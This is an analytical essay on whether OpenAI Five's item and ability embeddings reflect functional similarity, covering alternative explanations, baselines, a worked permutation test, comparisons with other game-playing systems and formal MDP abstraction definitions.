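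The same ability under two names is a kind of functional similarity, so it makes Raiman and colleagues' result less impressive but doesn't contradict it. The shared owners come from the scripts that buy items.

Timing is the most serious alternative explanation for the similar vectors of Death Prophet's Exorcism and Sven's God's Strength. Each is its hero's ultimate, or most powerful spell, and has a long cooldown and no target to choose. Berner and colleagues observed that OpenAI Five used abilities with long cooldowns more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. An agent that casts its ultimate early in most big fights will tend to give all such spells similar vectors. If timing explains the similarity, Crystal Maiden's Freezing Field should be about as close to God's Strength as Exorcism is, even though Freezing Field makes her stand still while a storm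 damages nearby enemies, and God's Strength makes Sven hit harder.

Whether this counts against the finding depends on what functional similarity means. It can mean being useful at the same moments, and the study's abstract claims only "situational similarity". But the plot's caption calls the pairs "functionally similar", and the text connects them with an abstraction of the game's mechanics. Similar timing would support the claim in the abstract but not the broader one. Timing also can't fully explain the results for the upgrades, which heroes use later in the game than the original items.

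Targeting could explain every pair, since the two actions in each pair seem to have the same target type. It is also the only explanation in the table that obviously fits Radiance and Ring of Basilius. The flat average is consistent with targeting if actions with different target types moved apart at the same time, as in the worked example below.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

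*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of neural networks has a similar problem, since many of its methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights. In one experiment, simple classifiers used the internal vectors of BERT, the language model mentioned earlier, to predict whether a film review was positive. They did far better than random guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

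An experiment with another language model, Pythia, shows how a poor baseline can mislead. The researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's vectors for their names. The embeddings, before any further layers, accounted for about 45% of the variation. Layers with random weights lowered this to about 38%, and the final trained layers did better than the random ones. Comparing the trained layers with guessing would have made it look as if they had added geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

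The OpenAI Five study measured similarity from before training began, so it includes a random network as a baseline. This network, version 0, had the same design as the final agent but random weights, and its chosen pairs were no more similar than other pairs. The later versions are partly trained networks, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends as baselines. The similarities are therefore not a "dead salmon" in the narrow sense of a result that a random network would also give.

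Yet version 0 is an unusually easy baseline to beat. A BERT with random weights still receives the words of the review, and its vectors retain information about them, whereas a row of random numbers in an embedding table contains no information about the item it stands for. Beating version 0 shows that training made the pairs similar, but not which feature of training did. The paper therefore asks researchers to state alternative hypotheses and build a baseline for each one. Raiman and colleagues have no baseline for shared owners, timing or targeting, and they don't give a measure of uncertainty, which the paper also asks for.

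The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them. Raiman and colleagues seem to be doing that kind of work when they write of "preliminary evidence". But their abstract makes a stronger claim, which needs a test: "We show that the agent can learn situational similarity across actions".

### A stronger test

Such a test would not require new methods, and most of it could use agents that OpenAI had already trained.

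1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of actions, preferably with a measure that changes of coordinates don't affect, and publish the whole distribution.
2. Ask experienced players who have not seen the vectors to rate the pairs, once for how alike their effects are and once for how alike the occasions for using them are. At ten seconds a pair, 4,950 pairs would take one player almost 14 hours for each question, so several players should divide them up, with enough overlap to measure how well they agree.
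3. Match each pair that the players rate as alike with control pairs that share its owners, timing or target type but not its function.
4. Use a permutation test to see how often arbitrary pairs do as well as the predicted ones.
5. Repeat all this in several training runs.

Dota 2 offers some good controls. The recipe for a Magic Wand includes both a Magic Stick and Iron Branches, but only the stick works like the wand. A player can plant a branch as a tree. If the stick and wand are similar because they share owners, the branch and wand should be similar too. This test assumes that the agent could plant branches. Planting a branch requires a spot on the map and using a wand does not, so targeting needs a separate control. Power Treads, boots that let their owner switch between three attributes, would be suitable because they also need no target. For the spells, God's Strength and Freezing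 Field would be a suitable control pair.

### A worked permutation test

A permutation test keeps the vectors fixed and changes which actions count as partners. Suppose there are six actions. Magic Stick, Magic Wand, Death Pulse and Scream of Pain need no target, while Orchid Malevolence and Bloodthorn need an enemy. Players who have not seen the vectors predict three pairs: Magic Stick and Magic Wand, the two damaging spells, and the two items that silence an enemy.

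There are 15 ways to divide six actions into three pairs. The cosines in this table are invented. Every pair that mixes the two target types has a cosine of −0.4.

| Pairs | Cosines | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stick–Wand, Pulse–Scream, Orchid–Bloodthorn (predicted) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.53 |
| Stick–Pulse, Wand–Scream, Orchid–Bloodthorn | 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Stick–Scream, Wand–Pulse, Orchid–Bloodthorn | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.47 |
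| Each of the other 12 ways | −0.4, −0.4, and 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.13 to −0.07 |

The predicted pairs average 0.53, while all 15 possible pairs of actions average 0.02. On a plot like the study's, this would look like strong evidence of functional similarity.

The p-value is the share of arrangements whose mean is at least as high as that of the predicted one, counting the predicted one itself:

p = (1 + number of other arrangements that do at least as well) / (1 + number of other arrangements)

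Here one of the 14 others does at least as well, so p = 2/15, or 0.13. With only three pairs, even a perfect prediction could not have given a p-value below 1/15, or 0.07. The same pattern across eleven pairs and several target types would easily pass the significance test.

But it would pass for the wrong reason, since twelve of the arrangements do badly only because they mix target types. A fair test of function should swap partners only within a type, which leaves the first three rows of the table. Two of those three do at least as well as the prediction, so p = 2/3. In this example, targeting accounts for the whole effect. Magic Stick is closer to Death Pulse, which damages enemies, than to Magic Wand.

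Could the restricted test work on the real data? The eleven plotted pairs contain 22 different actions. Judging by how players aim them, ten need no target, six need a unit, four need a point near a unit, and two are teleports. There are 945 ways to pair up the ten, 15 ways for the six, 3 for the four and only 1 for the teleports:

945 × 15 × 3 × 1 = 42,525

That is more than enough for a very low p-value, although the teleports contribute nothing because there is nothing else of their type to swap them with. The p-value would be trustworthy only if the test used the full list of pairs, or a subset chosen without looking at the cosines.

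Shared owners could still explain a low p-value, because the 22 actions include the five upgrades. Testing only the four spell pairs, the most informative in the study, would avoid this problem but could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however similar their vectors are. The spells in two of the pairs need no target and those in the other two need a point, so there are only 3 × 3 = 9 arrangements, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.11.

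Testing more spells would solve this. One extra pair of each target type would raise the number of arrangements to 15 × 15 = 225 and lower the smallest possible p-value to 0.004. The agent's 17 heroes have four spells each, or 68 in all. Some are passive and so have no action embedding, but the rest should include enough pairs.

### More than one agent

A permutation test on one agent can show that it learned similar vectors for entities that work alike, but not that another agent would. Testing that takes several training runs, each of which counts as one observation no matter how many pairs it contains. If function had no effect, the predicted pairs would be more similar than their controls in about half of runs, and the probability of this happening in all of five runs would be 1/32, or about 0.03.

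OpenAI had two full-sized agents, the original and Rerun, which learned the same game in different ways. Calculating the cosines in both would have taken almost no compute. The original also offers a natural experiment, because Berner and colleagues list the date they added each new feature. On October 12, 2018, at version 140,402, after the agent had been playing for more than three months, they added the Bottle, an item that restores health and mana. If function shapes the embeddings, the Bottle's vector should have moved toward the Magic Wand's over the following weeks, and moved less toward the vectors of items that have the same owners and target type but don't heal.

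## What have other game-playing systems shown?

If learning to play a game tends to give similar vectors to entities that work alike, the pattern should also appear outside Dota 2. The clearest examples come from models trained on records of play, most of it by humans, rather than from agents trained by reward. These models learn which actions or cards appear together, or which ones people prefer, so they show what structure the records contain rather than what an agent would learn by trying to win.

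Entities may form a tidy cluster because they do the same job, just because they appear together, like a gun and its ammunition, or because they share a label in the model's input, such as a word in their names.

### Actions in StarCraft II

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies. Each player picks one of three races, the Terrans, the Protoss or the Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Tennenholtz and Mannor trained Act2Vec, their skip-gram model for actions, on over two billion actions from more than a million recorded games by professionals and amateurs. The model learned one vector for each of more than 500 kinds of action, such as training a Marine, and ignored details such as where on the map the player clicked.

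They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a popular method for drawing vectors with many dimensions on a flat map. It converts the distances between vectors into probabilities that two points are neighbors, then arranges the points on the map so that their probabilities match the originals as closely as possible. Close neighbors usually stay close, but the distances between clusters mean little, and a different random start can produce a different map.

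Each race's actions formed a separate cluster, with the actions that all races use in the middle. The rules of the game make this almost inevitable. A Terran player takes Terran actions throughout the game, so the actions before and after a Terran action are nearly all Terran too. Grouping actions by co-occurrence can hide similarities in function. The three races' workers, the SCV, the Probe and the Drone, all gather resources and put up buildings, so training any of them serves much the same purpose. But the three training actions are far apart on a map divided by race.

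A separate map of the Terran actions seems to group them more by function, with regions for training units, constructing buildings, researching upgrades and using special effects. But one cluster contains the actions for training Marines, Marauders, Medivacs and Widow Mines. Marines and Marauders are soldiers, while a Medivac is an aircraft that carries and heals soldiers, so it is a poor replacement for either. Tennenholtz and Mannor attribute the cluster to a common strategy of using these units together. They give the same explanation for why the Ghost and the Nuke are close. A Ghost is the soldier who calls down the nuclear missile, so neither is much use as a replacement for the other.

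The skip-gram produces such clusters because actions that players take in quick succession have mostly the same neighbors. If the context window covers ten actions on either side, two consecutive actions share 18 of their 20 neighbors. Actions that complement each other can therefore get vectors as similar as those of actions that can replace each other.

The StarCraft maps have no baseline, but Tennenholtz and Mannor compared Act2Vec with alternatives in a drawing task. An agent had to draw a square and received reward only if the finished shape was rectangular. The agent represented the drawing so far as the sum of its strokes' vectors. It learned better with Act2Vec's vectors, which came from human drawings, than with random vectors or one-hot vectors, which are all zeros except for a single 1. The advantage was greatest for larger squares, where the reward took longer to arrive. Something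 in the human drawings evidently helped the agent, but it could have been the usual order of the strokes rather than any similarity between them.

The clearest functional clusters in the study come from a simple maze. A person steered through it with three moves (forward, turn left and turn right), and Act2Vec learned vectors for short sequences of moves. The vectors clustered by how far the sequences went forward and which way they turned, and those for left and right turns mirrored each other. An agent then used the vectors in a different game, where it had to collect good apples and avoid bad ones. It earned 20% more reward with sequences of two moves than with single moves. Sequences of three helped only when the agent explored by picking a cluster first and then a sequence from it.

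### Moves in chess and cards in poker

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, applied a similar method to chess. They wanted to shrink large games by merging similar actions, without analyzing each game by hand. They trained GloVe, which builds word vectors from how often words occur near each other, on 2.9 gigabytes of expert games. They treated each distinct move in chess notation as one word and did not give the model the letters in it.

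They then listed the seven nearest neighbors of three moves. One was Qf7+, in which a queen moves to f7 and gives check. All seven of its neighbors are also queen checks on nearby squares, without a capture. Another was exd8=Q, in which a pawn captures on d8 and becomes a queen. Five of its neighbors are also moves in which a pawn captures and promotes, and the other two, Rcxd8 and Rbxd8, are rook captures on d8.

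Those two rook moves are most likely the opponent's reply. White's pawn becomes a queen on d8 and Black's rook takes it, so the moves have nearly opposite effects but often occur one after the other. The third move, Bxb5, has a similar mixture of neighbors. A knight's capture on b5 could replace the bishop's capture, whereas a pawn's capture on b5 is often the answer to it. Even the queen checks could be neighbors because they follow each other, since a player chasing a king may give several checks in a row. Kim and Sandholm describe such neighbors as strategically similar, but they don't separate moves that could replace each other from moves that follow each other. One could separate them by counting how often two moves were both legal in the same position and how often they occurred within ten moves of each other.

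They also took vectors for the same moves from two general-purpose text models, by OpenAI and Google, which can read the letters in each move's notation. Both models placed Bxb6 among the nearest neighbors of Bxb5, which reflects how similarly the two moves are written. No bishop can ever capture on both squares, because a bishop always stays on squares of one color, and b5 and b6 have different colors.

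Kim and Sandholm's poker experiment comes closer to testing whether vectors reflect function. In their version of Kuhn poker, two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a deck of 256. There is one round of betting, with a single one-chip bet allowed, and the higher card wins if nobody folds. Kim and Sandholm computed an equilibrium strategy, recorded a billion hands played with it, and trained GloVe on the records. The nearest neighbors of card 127 were all between 119 and 126, although the training data didn't state the order of the cards. The data did include results, because each record ended with the chips won and lost.

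They next merged cards with similar vectors, solved the smaller game, and measured how much a perfect opponent could win against the resulting strategy in the full game. These strategies generally lost less than those from randomly merged cards, and the gap widened as the number of groups grew. Merging cards by rank, as poker programs often do, worked better still. Unlike the maps, this test measures how much a strategy loses by treating entities with similar vectors as interchangeable, and compares that with the loss from arbitrary groups.

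### Cards in *Magic: The Gathering*

In a *Magic* draft, eight players each open a pack of 15 cards, take one and pass the rest on. They continue until the cards run out, then do the same with two more packs. In *Predicting Human Card Selection in Magic*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2021) trained a network to predict people's choices in 107,949 drafts with a set of 265 cards. The network received only each card's identity, as a one-hot vector.

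It learned a vector of 256 numbers for each card and for each collection of cards that a player might hold. Training placed the card that the player took, p, closer to the player's collection, a, than a card the player rejected, n. The penalty for each such pair was

max( d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 1, 0 )

where d is the ordinary distance between two vectors. If the chosen card is at distance 2 and the rejected card at distance 2.4, the penalty is 0.6. It reaches zero once the rejected card is farther away by at least 1. The network predicted 84% of the players' choices, compared with 49% for the best earlier method.

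On a t-SNE map, the cards clustered by color, a basic property of *Magic* cards, although the network had no information about it. Cards of two colors lay between the clusters for those colors because they fit collections that contain both. The clusters reflect which cards players collect together rather than function in the usual sense. Most decks use only two colors, so a player with many black cards keeps taking black cards, whatever those cards do. *Murder*, a black card, destroys a creature, and *Spit Flame*, a red one, deals 4 damage to a creature, which often kills it. A map organized by color separates them even though they do much the same job.

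The vectors did capture a form of equal worth. The closer a card's vector was to the vector for an empty collection, the more often players tended to take that card first. The rank correlation between closeness and how often players took a card first was 0.74 (Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely).

Bertram and colleagues report that black cards formed two clusters in the published version of their map but a more connected group in other runs. They also compared each card's distance from the empty collection on the map with its distance in the full space, and found a rank correlation of 0.62. The map was a reasonable guide, but some isolated points and clusters were badly misplaced.

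In a later study, *Learning With Generalised Card Representations for "Magic: The Gathering"*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2024) gave a network each card's characteristics, text and picture, along with statistics about its use. The network predicted 55% of players' choices from a set of cards it had never seen, and these cards also clustered by color. This is less surprising than the earlier result because color was now part of the input. The researchers suspect that with limited data such models rely on shallow features like color instead of learning what a card does.

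One of their comparisons is directly relevant to embeddings that start out random. A network that received a fixed random vector for each card predicted 68% of people's choices among cards seen in training, the same share as a network that received full descriptions. Among cards not seen in training, it predicted 24%, close to the 22% expected from guessing, while the network with descriptions predicted 43%. A network can therefore learn how people use a card from the card's identity alone, but only if its training includes examples of people using that card.

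*Magic* cards of the same color and StarCraft units of the same race tend to appear together, and this affected their vectors more than their function did. *Entity Embedding as Game Representation* (2020) describes the opposite pattern in a model that compresses descriptions of entities from several video games. Entities with similar mechanics from different games had more similar vectors than entities with different mechanics from the same game. However, the evidence consists of selected examples, and the model was given descriptions of what entities do, which makes its task much easier than starting from their names.

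### Maps of whole situations

Research on agents trained by reward has mostly compared whole situations rather than entities. In an early example, Mnih and colleagues (*Nature*, February 2015) studied DQN, an agent that learned to play many Atari games from the screen and the score. They fed screens to the trained network, recorded its internal vector for each one, and mapped the vectors with t-SNE. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) presented more detailed maps for the same kind of agent.

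Research on these agents often includes such maps, according to *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018). The paper notes that each map shows how a single agent represents the game, and that it is unclear how to use the method to compare several agents. It instead maps the contents of the game console's memory, which have the same format whichever agent is playing. These maps can be used to compare where agents go in a game, but they don't show how the agents represent it.

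*Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) raises a more basic objection. The scenery in the Atari games was fixed, so situations with the same meaning also looked alike. Almost any network, even one that has learned nothing about the game, will give similar vectors to two screens that show the same room with the player in nearly the same place.

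### Procgen

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained agents on four games from Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels and scenery each time. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method also used to train OpenAI Five. In Ninja, one of the four games, the agent jumps from ledge to ledge toward a mushroom at the far right.

For the main comparison they collected nearly 25,000 situations from the game CoinRun. The ordinary PPO agent's vectors spread across the t-SNE map without forming clear clusters. The clear clusters came from another agent, whose network had an extra module trained along with the rest:

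1. A small network compresses the vector for each situation to two numbers, while keeping the distances between situations as similar as possible.
2. The module assigns each resulting point to the nearest of eight cluster centers.
3. The network adds the number of the cluster to the information it uses to choose an action.

Training also moved the cluster centers toward the points around them. Zhang and colleagues explain that the combined objective indirectly draws the points in a cluster closer together, and that this also brings the network's original vectors closer together. They still conclude that the clustering is inherent in reinforcement learning. Their plots are evidence against this, because the clusters became clear only when the training objective encouraged them.

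The ordinary agent may still have represented similar situations in similar ways. If its vectors changed smoothly as it approached the goal, for instance, neighboring points would be similar, but no gaps would divide them into clusters. The t-SNE map is also weak evidence for either conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues removed half the situations or changed the random seed, the map of their own agent changed drastically.

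Fifteen hired raters checked whether the clusters made sense to people. Each watched video clips, grouped by cluster, from two of three games and rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each game.

| Statement | Jumper | FruitBot | Ninja |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clips in each cluster consistently show the same skill | 4.24 | 4.10 | 4.30 |
| The clips match the description of the skill | 4.36 | 4.16 | 4.20 |
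| The skills help in understanding the game and the agent's decisions | 4.50 | 4.10 | 4.20 |

The raters generally agreed with the statements, but all the clips came from the agent with the extra module. Nobody rated clips sorted by an untrained network, by how the screen looked, or by the ordinary agent's vectors. The raters also read skill descriptions that the researchers had written after looking at the clusters. Without a control, we can't tell how much a score like 4.2 reflects the agent's representation and how much it reflects people's readiness to see a pattern they have been told about.

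A comparison with an untrained network tests more directly whether the clusters simply group screens that look alike. Zhang and colleagues measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between each screen and the average screen of its cluster. In Ninja, the average distance was 88 for the untrained network and 142 for the trained one. It rose from 77 to 100 in FruitBot, but only from 105 to 110 in Jumper. The screens within a cluster thus looked less alike after training, which rules out a simple grouping by appearance. However, an arbitrary grouping would also contain screens that look different.

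Two smaller findings show that a map of situations can reveal little about entities. In Jumper, the agent searches a cave for a carrot, guided by a radar in the corner of the screen. When Zhang and colleagues erased the carrot from one screen, the screen stayed in the same cluster, so the agent was evidently relying on the radar. Similar vectors for two situations with carrots would therefore show nothing about how the network represents carrots. In Ninja, the cluster for approaching the mushroom depended on the wall at the right-hand edge rather than on the mushroom. In one episode, the agent saw such a wall without a mushroom and walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time.

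### A retrieval test in a text game

A more quantitative approach is to check whether situations with similar vectors call for the same action. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Agentic Episodic Control*, using BabyAI-Text, a game in which an agent reads descriptions such as "You see a grey key 1 step right" and follows instructions. They identified the best action by hand in 300 situations, 100 for each of three actions. For each situation, they then counted how many of its nearest neighbors had the same best action. With random vectors, about 33% would match.

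One set of vectors came from DRRN, a standard agent for text games, after 70,000 steps of training. These vectors did only modestly better than those from the same network before training. The untrained network is the right baseline because it already gives similar vectors to similar descriptions.

However, it is a weak test of what an agent can learn from reward, because this agent had barely learned to play. Its success rate across five tasks ranged from 0% to 14%. Yang and colleagues note that such an agent might develop better representations with much more training. A fair test would use an agent that plays well, as OpenAI Five did.

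The best vectors in the test scored over 95% for the single nearest neighbor. They came from descriptions that a large language model had rewritten to include phrases such as "target right" and to list the blocked neighboring squares. Giving the target's direction is close to naming the best action, so this score again depends heavily on a visible label.

### Cosine similarity in *Alien*

In *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained Rainbow, an Atari agent, on a second task, which was to judge whether two combinations of a situation and an action lead to similar returns. A return is the total reward that follows, with later rewards counting for less. Like Raiman and colleagues, they used cosine similarity, but they compared these combinations.

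To find examples with similar returns, the researchers cut each recorded game into stretches, starting a new one whenever the agent received a reward. They treated two moments from the same stretch as a similar pair and two moments drawn at random as a dissimilar pair. In the game *Alien*, the vectors of same-stretch pairs became similar during training, and those of random pairs became dissimilar. The extra task sped up both changes.

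The result is unsurprising for the agent with the extra task, because that task trained the network to tell the two kinds of pair apart. Liu and colleagues also plotted the ordinary Rainbow agent and found the same tendency, but it appeared later, once the agent had learned a good policy. This is some evidence that reward alone can make vectors similar when the expected rewards are similar.

A simpler possible explanation is that two moments from the same stretch between rewards are usually close together in the game, so their screens look alike, whereas two random moments may come from different games. A better control would be pairs of moments that are equally close in time but have a reward between them. The policy is also "good" only in relative terms. After 100,000 steps, the agent with the extra task scored 854 points in *Alien*, compared with 7,128 for an average human.

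The study came close to measuring entity embeddings. Its network learned an embedding for each action and multiplied it, number by number, by the vector for the situation. But Liu and colleagues compared only the products, which can be similar even when the action embeddings are not. Suppose two actions have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, and the situation's vector is (3, 0.1). The products are (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.998.

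Recent work still focuses on whole situations rather than individual entities. In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025), Curry, Lagasse and colleagues trained a PPO agent to collect two coins while avoiding moving spotlights, then studied its vectors for about 4,500 screens. They estimated the local dimension around each vector, which is the number of independent directions in which its neighbors spread out. For example, the local dimension is 3 if doubling the radius around a vector takes in eight times as many neighbors. Screens with few spotlights mostly had dimensions between 6 and 10, and crowded screens had dimensions up to 21. The two coins had different colors but earned the same reward, so the researchers could have used this agent to test whether equivalent entities lead to similar vectors, but they were investigating the shape of the space instead.

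### Vectors for units, monsters and goals

A few studies compare vectors for separate entities in agents that learn from reward, though usually with some extra training. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) used combat tasks from StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit. Its method learned a vector for each agent from that agent's transitions and rewards, then used the vectors to decide which agents should share a network. Units of the same type clustered together, as expected, since the types differ in speed, health and damage. Within a type, the vectors also varied with the units' starting positions on the map.

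In two other tasks, agents of the same color ended up in the same cluster. Neither the agents nor the model that produced the vectors could observe color, so the model could only have learned the grouping from what happened to the agents. This is good evidence that a model can learn from experience which agents are of the same kind, even when it can't observe the kind directly. But the model was trained to produce vectors for grouping agents, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary policy would group them.

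*Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* (2023) studied RTFM, a game in which the agent must read the rules to learn which monster to fight and which items will help. A monster can be the target in one game and a decoy in the next. The agent's vectors for entities formed four clusters: target monsters, decoy monsters, useful items and useless items. Different entities with the same role fell into the same cluster, although the agent was never given the roles as labels. This is the closest of these results to similarity by function, because an entity's role determines what the agent should do with it. However, the vectors came from a method designed to find such concepts, and the network computed them anew for each situation instead of looking them up in a table.

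The closest parallel to an ordinary embedding table gave the opposite result from OpenAI Five, which had similar pairs of vectors. *ACTRCE* (2019) trained agents in VizDoom, a three-dimensional game world, to walk to objects that differed in type, color and size. One agent received each goal as a one-hot identity number, and two others received it as a sentence. All three learned the task. The goal vectors from sentences correlated in blocks by color and shape, while those from identity numbers had almost no correlation with one another.

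The blocks may come partly from the wording, because instructions for two red objects share the word "red". The lack of correlation in the other agent is more informative, because it shows that an agent can learn from reward to pursue related goals without giving them similar vectors. This doesn't contradict the learning mechanism described earlier, because the goals were inputs and later layers could handle whatever they had in common. Two goals that share a color also work differently, since the agent usually has to walk to a different place for each. A better test would give the agent two identity numbers for exactly the same goal and check whether their vectors converged.

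Among the reward-trained agents described in this section, researchers directly compared vectors for bare identity numbers only for the agent in *ACTRCE*. Other such comparisons may exist, perhaps as embedding plots in appendices, because researchers have also trained agents for StarCraft II, Hearthstone, Pokémon and NetHack, which all have many named entities. Dominion, a card game in which players build their decks as they play, would also be a good place to look. *Playing Various Strategies in Dominion with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gerigk and Engels, 2023) describes an agent trained to make every decision without hand-written rules. Its strength depends on finding combinations of cards, so one could check whether cards that play the same role in a combination have similar vectors.

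| System | Training signal | Things compared | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act2Vec, StarCraft II | Neighboring actions in human games | Action vectors | None | Clusters by race, kind of action and joint use |
| GloVe, chess | Nearby moves in expert games | Nearest neighbors of three moves | None | Similar moves, but also likely replies |
| GloVe, Kuhn poker | Records of equilibrium play | Cost of merging cards | Random groups; groups by rank | Better than random, worse than rank |
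| *Magic* drafting, 2021 | Human choices | Card vectors | None for the clusters | Clusters by color, which was not an input |
| *Magic* drafting, 2024 | Human choices | Card vectors, including new cards | None for the clusters | Clusters by color, which was an input |
| DQN, Atari | Reward | Situations | None that separates meaning from looks | Similar-looking situations cluster |
| PPO, Procgen | Reward | Situations | Agent with clustering module | No clear clusters |
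| PPO with clustering module, Procgen | Reward and clustering objective | Situations and video clips | Untrained network, but not for the ratings | Clear clusters; ratings of 4.1 to 4.5 out of 5 |
| DRRN, BabyAI-Text | Reward | 300 situations with known best actions | Untrained network | Modest improvement |
| Rainbow, *Alien* | Reward | Situations combined with actions | Random pairs | Same-stretch pairs become similar |
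| Rainbow with return task, *Alien* | Reward and comparison of returns | Situations combined with actions | Random pairs; ordinary Rainbow | The same, but sooner |
| Selective sharing, StarCraft II | Transitions and rewards | Unit vectors | Grouping expected by humans | Clusters by unit type |
| Concept learning, RTFM | Reward and concept objective | Entity vectors | None on the map | Clusters by role |
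| *ACTRCE*, VizDoom | Reward | Vectors for numbered goals | Agents given goals as sentences | Almost no correlation |

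## When does grouping similar entities count as abstraction?

Abstraction means treating different entities as instances of one kind, so that what an agent learns about one applies to the others. An agent can have similar vectors for two entities without doing this. Raiman and colleagues suspected abstraction because OpenAI Five coped with game changes and human opponents, and they looked for signs of it in the embeddings, but each step of that argument has a gap.

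### From robust play to abstraction

OpenAI Five was playing unfamiliar people, but it had already encountered most of the things in their games. Its opponents chose from the same 17 heroes it had trained with, and its engineers had varied the heroes and purchases in training to prepare it for many strategies. According to OpenAI, it had played about 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2 by April 2019. With that much varied practice, an agent could do well against people without treating any two items as one kind. It also had weaknesses, and Berner and colleagues report that 29 of the 3,193 teams in the public games beat it, winning 42 games in total.

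More surprisingly, the agent could play alongside humans, even though copies of it had controlled all five heroes on a team during training. OpenAI had assumed that mixed teams would need their own training, but they didn't. This is generalization to new teammates rather than to new items.

The game changes added new items, but the agent then trained with them. Even if its robustness depended on abstraction, that abstraction could be in the later layers rather than the embeddings. Similar embeddings can also have other causes, so the plotted similarities fit the hypothesis but are not strong evidence for it.

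### Merging two items without loss

There are exact definitions of when a decision-maker can ignore a difference in a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, sort an MDP's states into blocks. Two states p and q can share a block if, for every action a and every block B,

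R(p, a) = R(q, a) and P(next state in B | p, a) = P(next state in B | q, a)

This relation is called bisimulation, a term from the study of computer processes. Dean and Givan's algorithm finds the blocks by first grouping states that have the same rewards. If two states in a block have different chances of reaching some block, the algorithm separates them, and it continues until no block needs splitting. The result is the coarsest grouping that meets the definition. Solving the smaller problem exactly also gives an exact solution of the original.

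But this definition compares the same action in both states. "Use the Magic Stick" heals a hero who has a stick and does nothing for a hero who has only a wand, so the definition would treat the two states as different.

Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, removed this restriction. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a square grid with its goal in the top right corner. Going east from a square below the diagonal is equivalent to going north from its mirror image above the diagonal. Their MDP homomorphism therefore relabels actions as well as states. A function f maps each state s to a state of the smaller problem, and a function g_s, which can differ from state to state, maps the actions. The smaller problem has rewards R′ and probabilities P′ such that

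R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

P′(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = the total probability, after a in s, of all states that f maps to f(s′)

In a simplified game, a wounded hero carries either a stick or a wand, each of which can be used once. The hero can fight immediately or heal first, and wins 30% of fights when wounded and 80% when healed. The game ends after the fight, with 1 point for a win and nothing for a loss. A reward counts for 0.9 times as much for each step it is delayed.

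| Situation and action | After merging | Expected reward now | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wounded with stick, use stick | Wounded, heal | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Wounded with wand, use wand | Wounded, heal | 0 | 0.72 |
| Wounded with stick, fight | Wounded, fight | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wounded with wand, fight | Wounded, fight | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Healed with empty stick, fight | Healed, fight | 0.8 | 0.8 |
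| Healed with empty wand, fight | Healed, fight | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The merged game has three choices instead of six. Its best policy is to heal and then fight, which becomes "use the stick" for one hero and "use the wand" for the other. Ravindran and Barto prove that merging this way always preserves the best values, and that an optimal policy for the small problem gives an optimal policy for the large one.

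In the real game, this merge fails even when both items have ten charges. The next enemy spell gives the wand an eleventh charge but leaves the stick at ten, so the two situations lead to different ones. A less strict approach is to measure how far two states are from being equivalent. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012) discusses measures of this kind, which use the Kantorovich distance between two probability distributions. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving probability between outcomes, and the Kantorovich distance is the smallest possible total of the probability moved times the distance it moves. If a hero survives 80% of the time after using the stick and 85% after using the wand, and survival and death are a distance of 1 apart, the Kantorovich distance is 0.05.

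Both definitions require much more than nearby vectors. Rewards and consequences must match in every state, but a Magic Wand and a Force Staff could get similar vectors just because heroes use both when in danger. Each entity must also belong to exactly one group, which cosine similarity doesn't guarantee. If three vectors point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, each neighboring pair has a cosine of 0.87, but the outer two have a cosine of only 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore group the middle entity with each of the others without grouping those two together.

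However, these definitions describe only the game. The stick and the wand in the example are equivalent whether or not an agent has learned that they are, so one must test the agent to find out.

### Swapping embeddings

A simple intervention is to replace the Magic Stick's embedding with the Magic Wand's, without changing anything else, and see whether the agent plays differently. Suppose the action embeddings are (1, 0.2) for the stick, (0.9, 0.3) for the wand, (0.5, 0.5) for attacking and (−0.5, 0.8) for the Town Portal Scroll. With the hidden state (2, 1), the stick scores 2.2 and attacking scores 1.5. If these two are the only available actions, the agent uses the stick 67% of the time. It uses the stick 65% of the time if the stick has the wand's embedding, and 15% if it has the scroll's.

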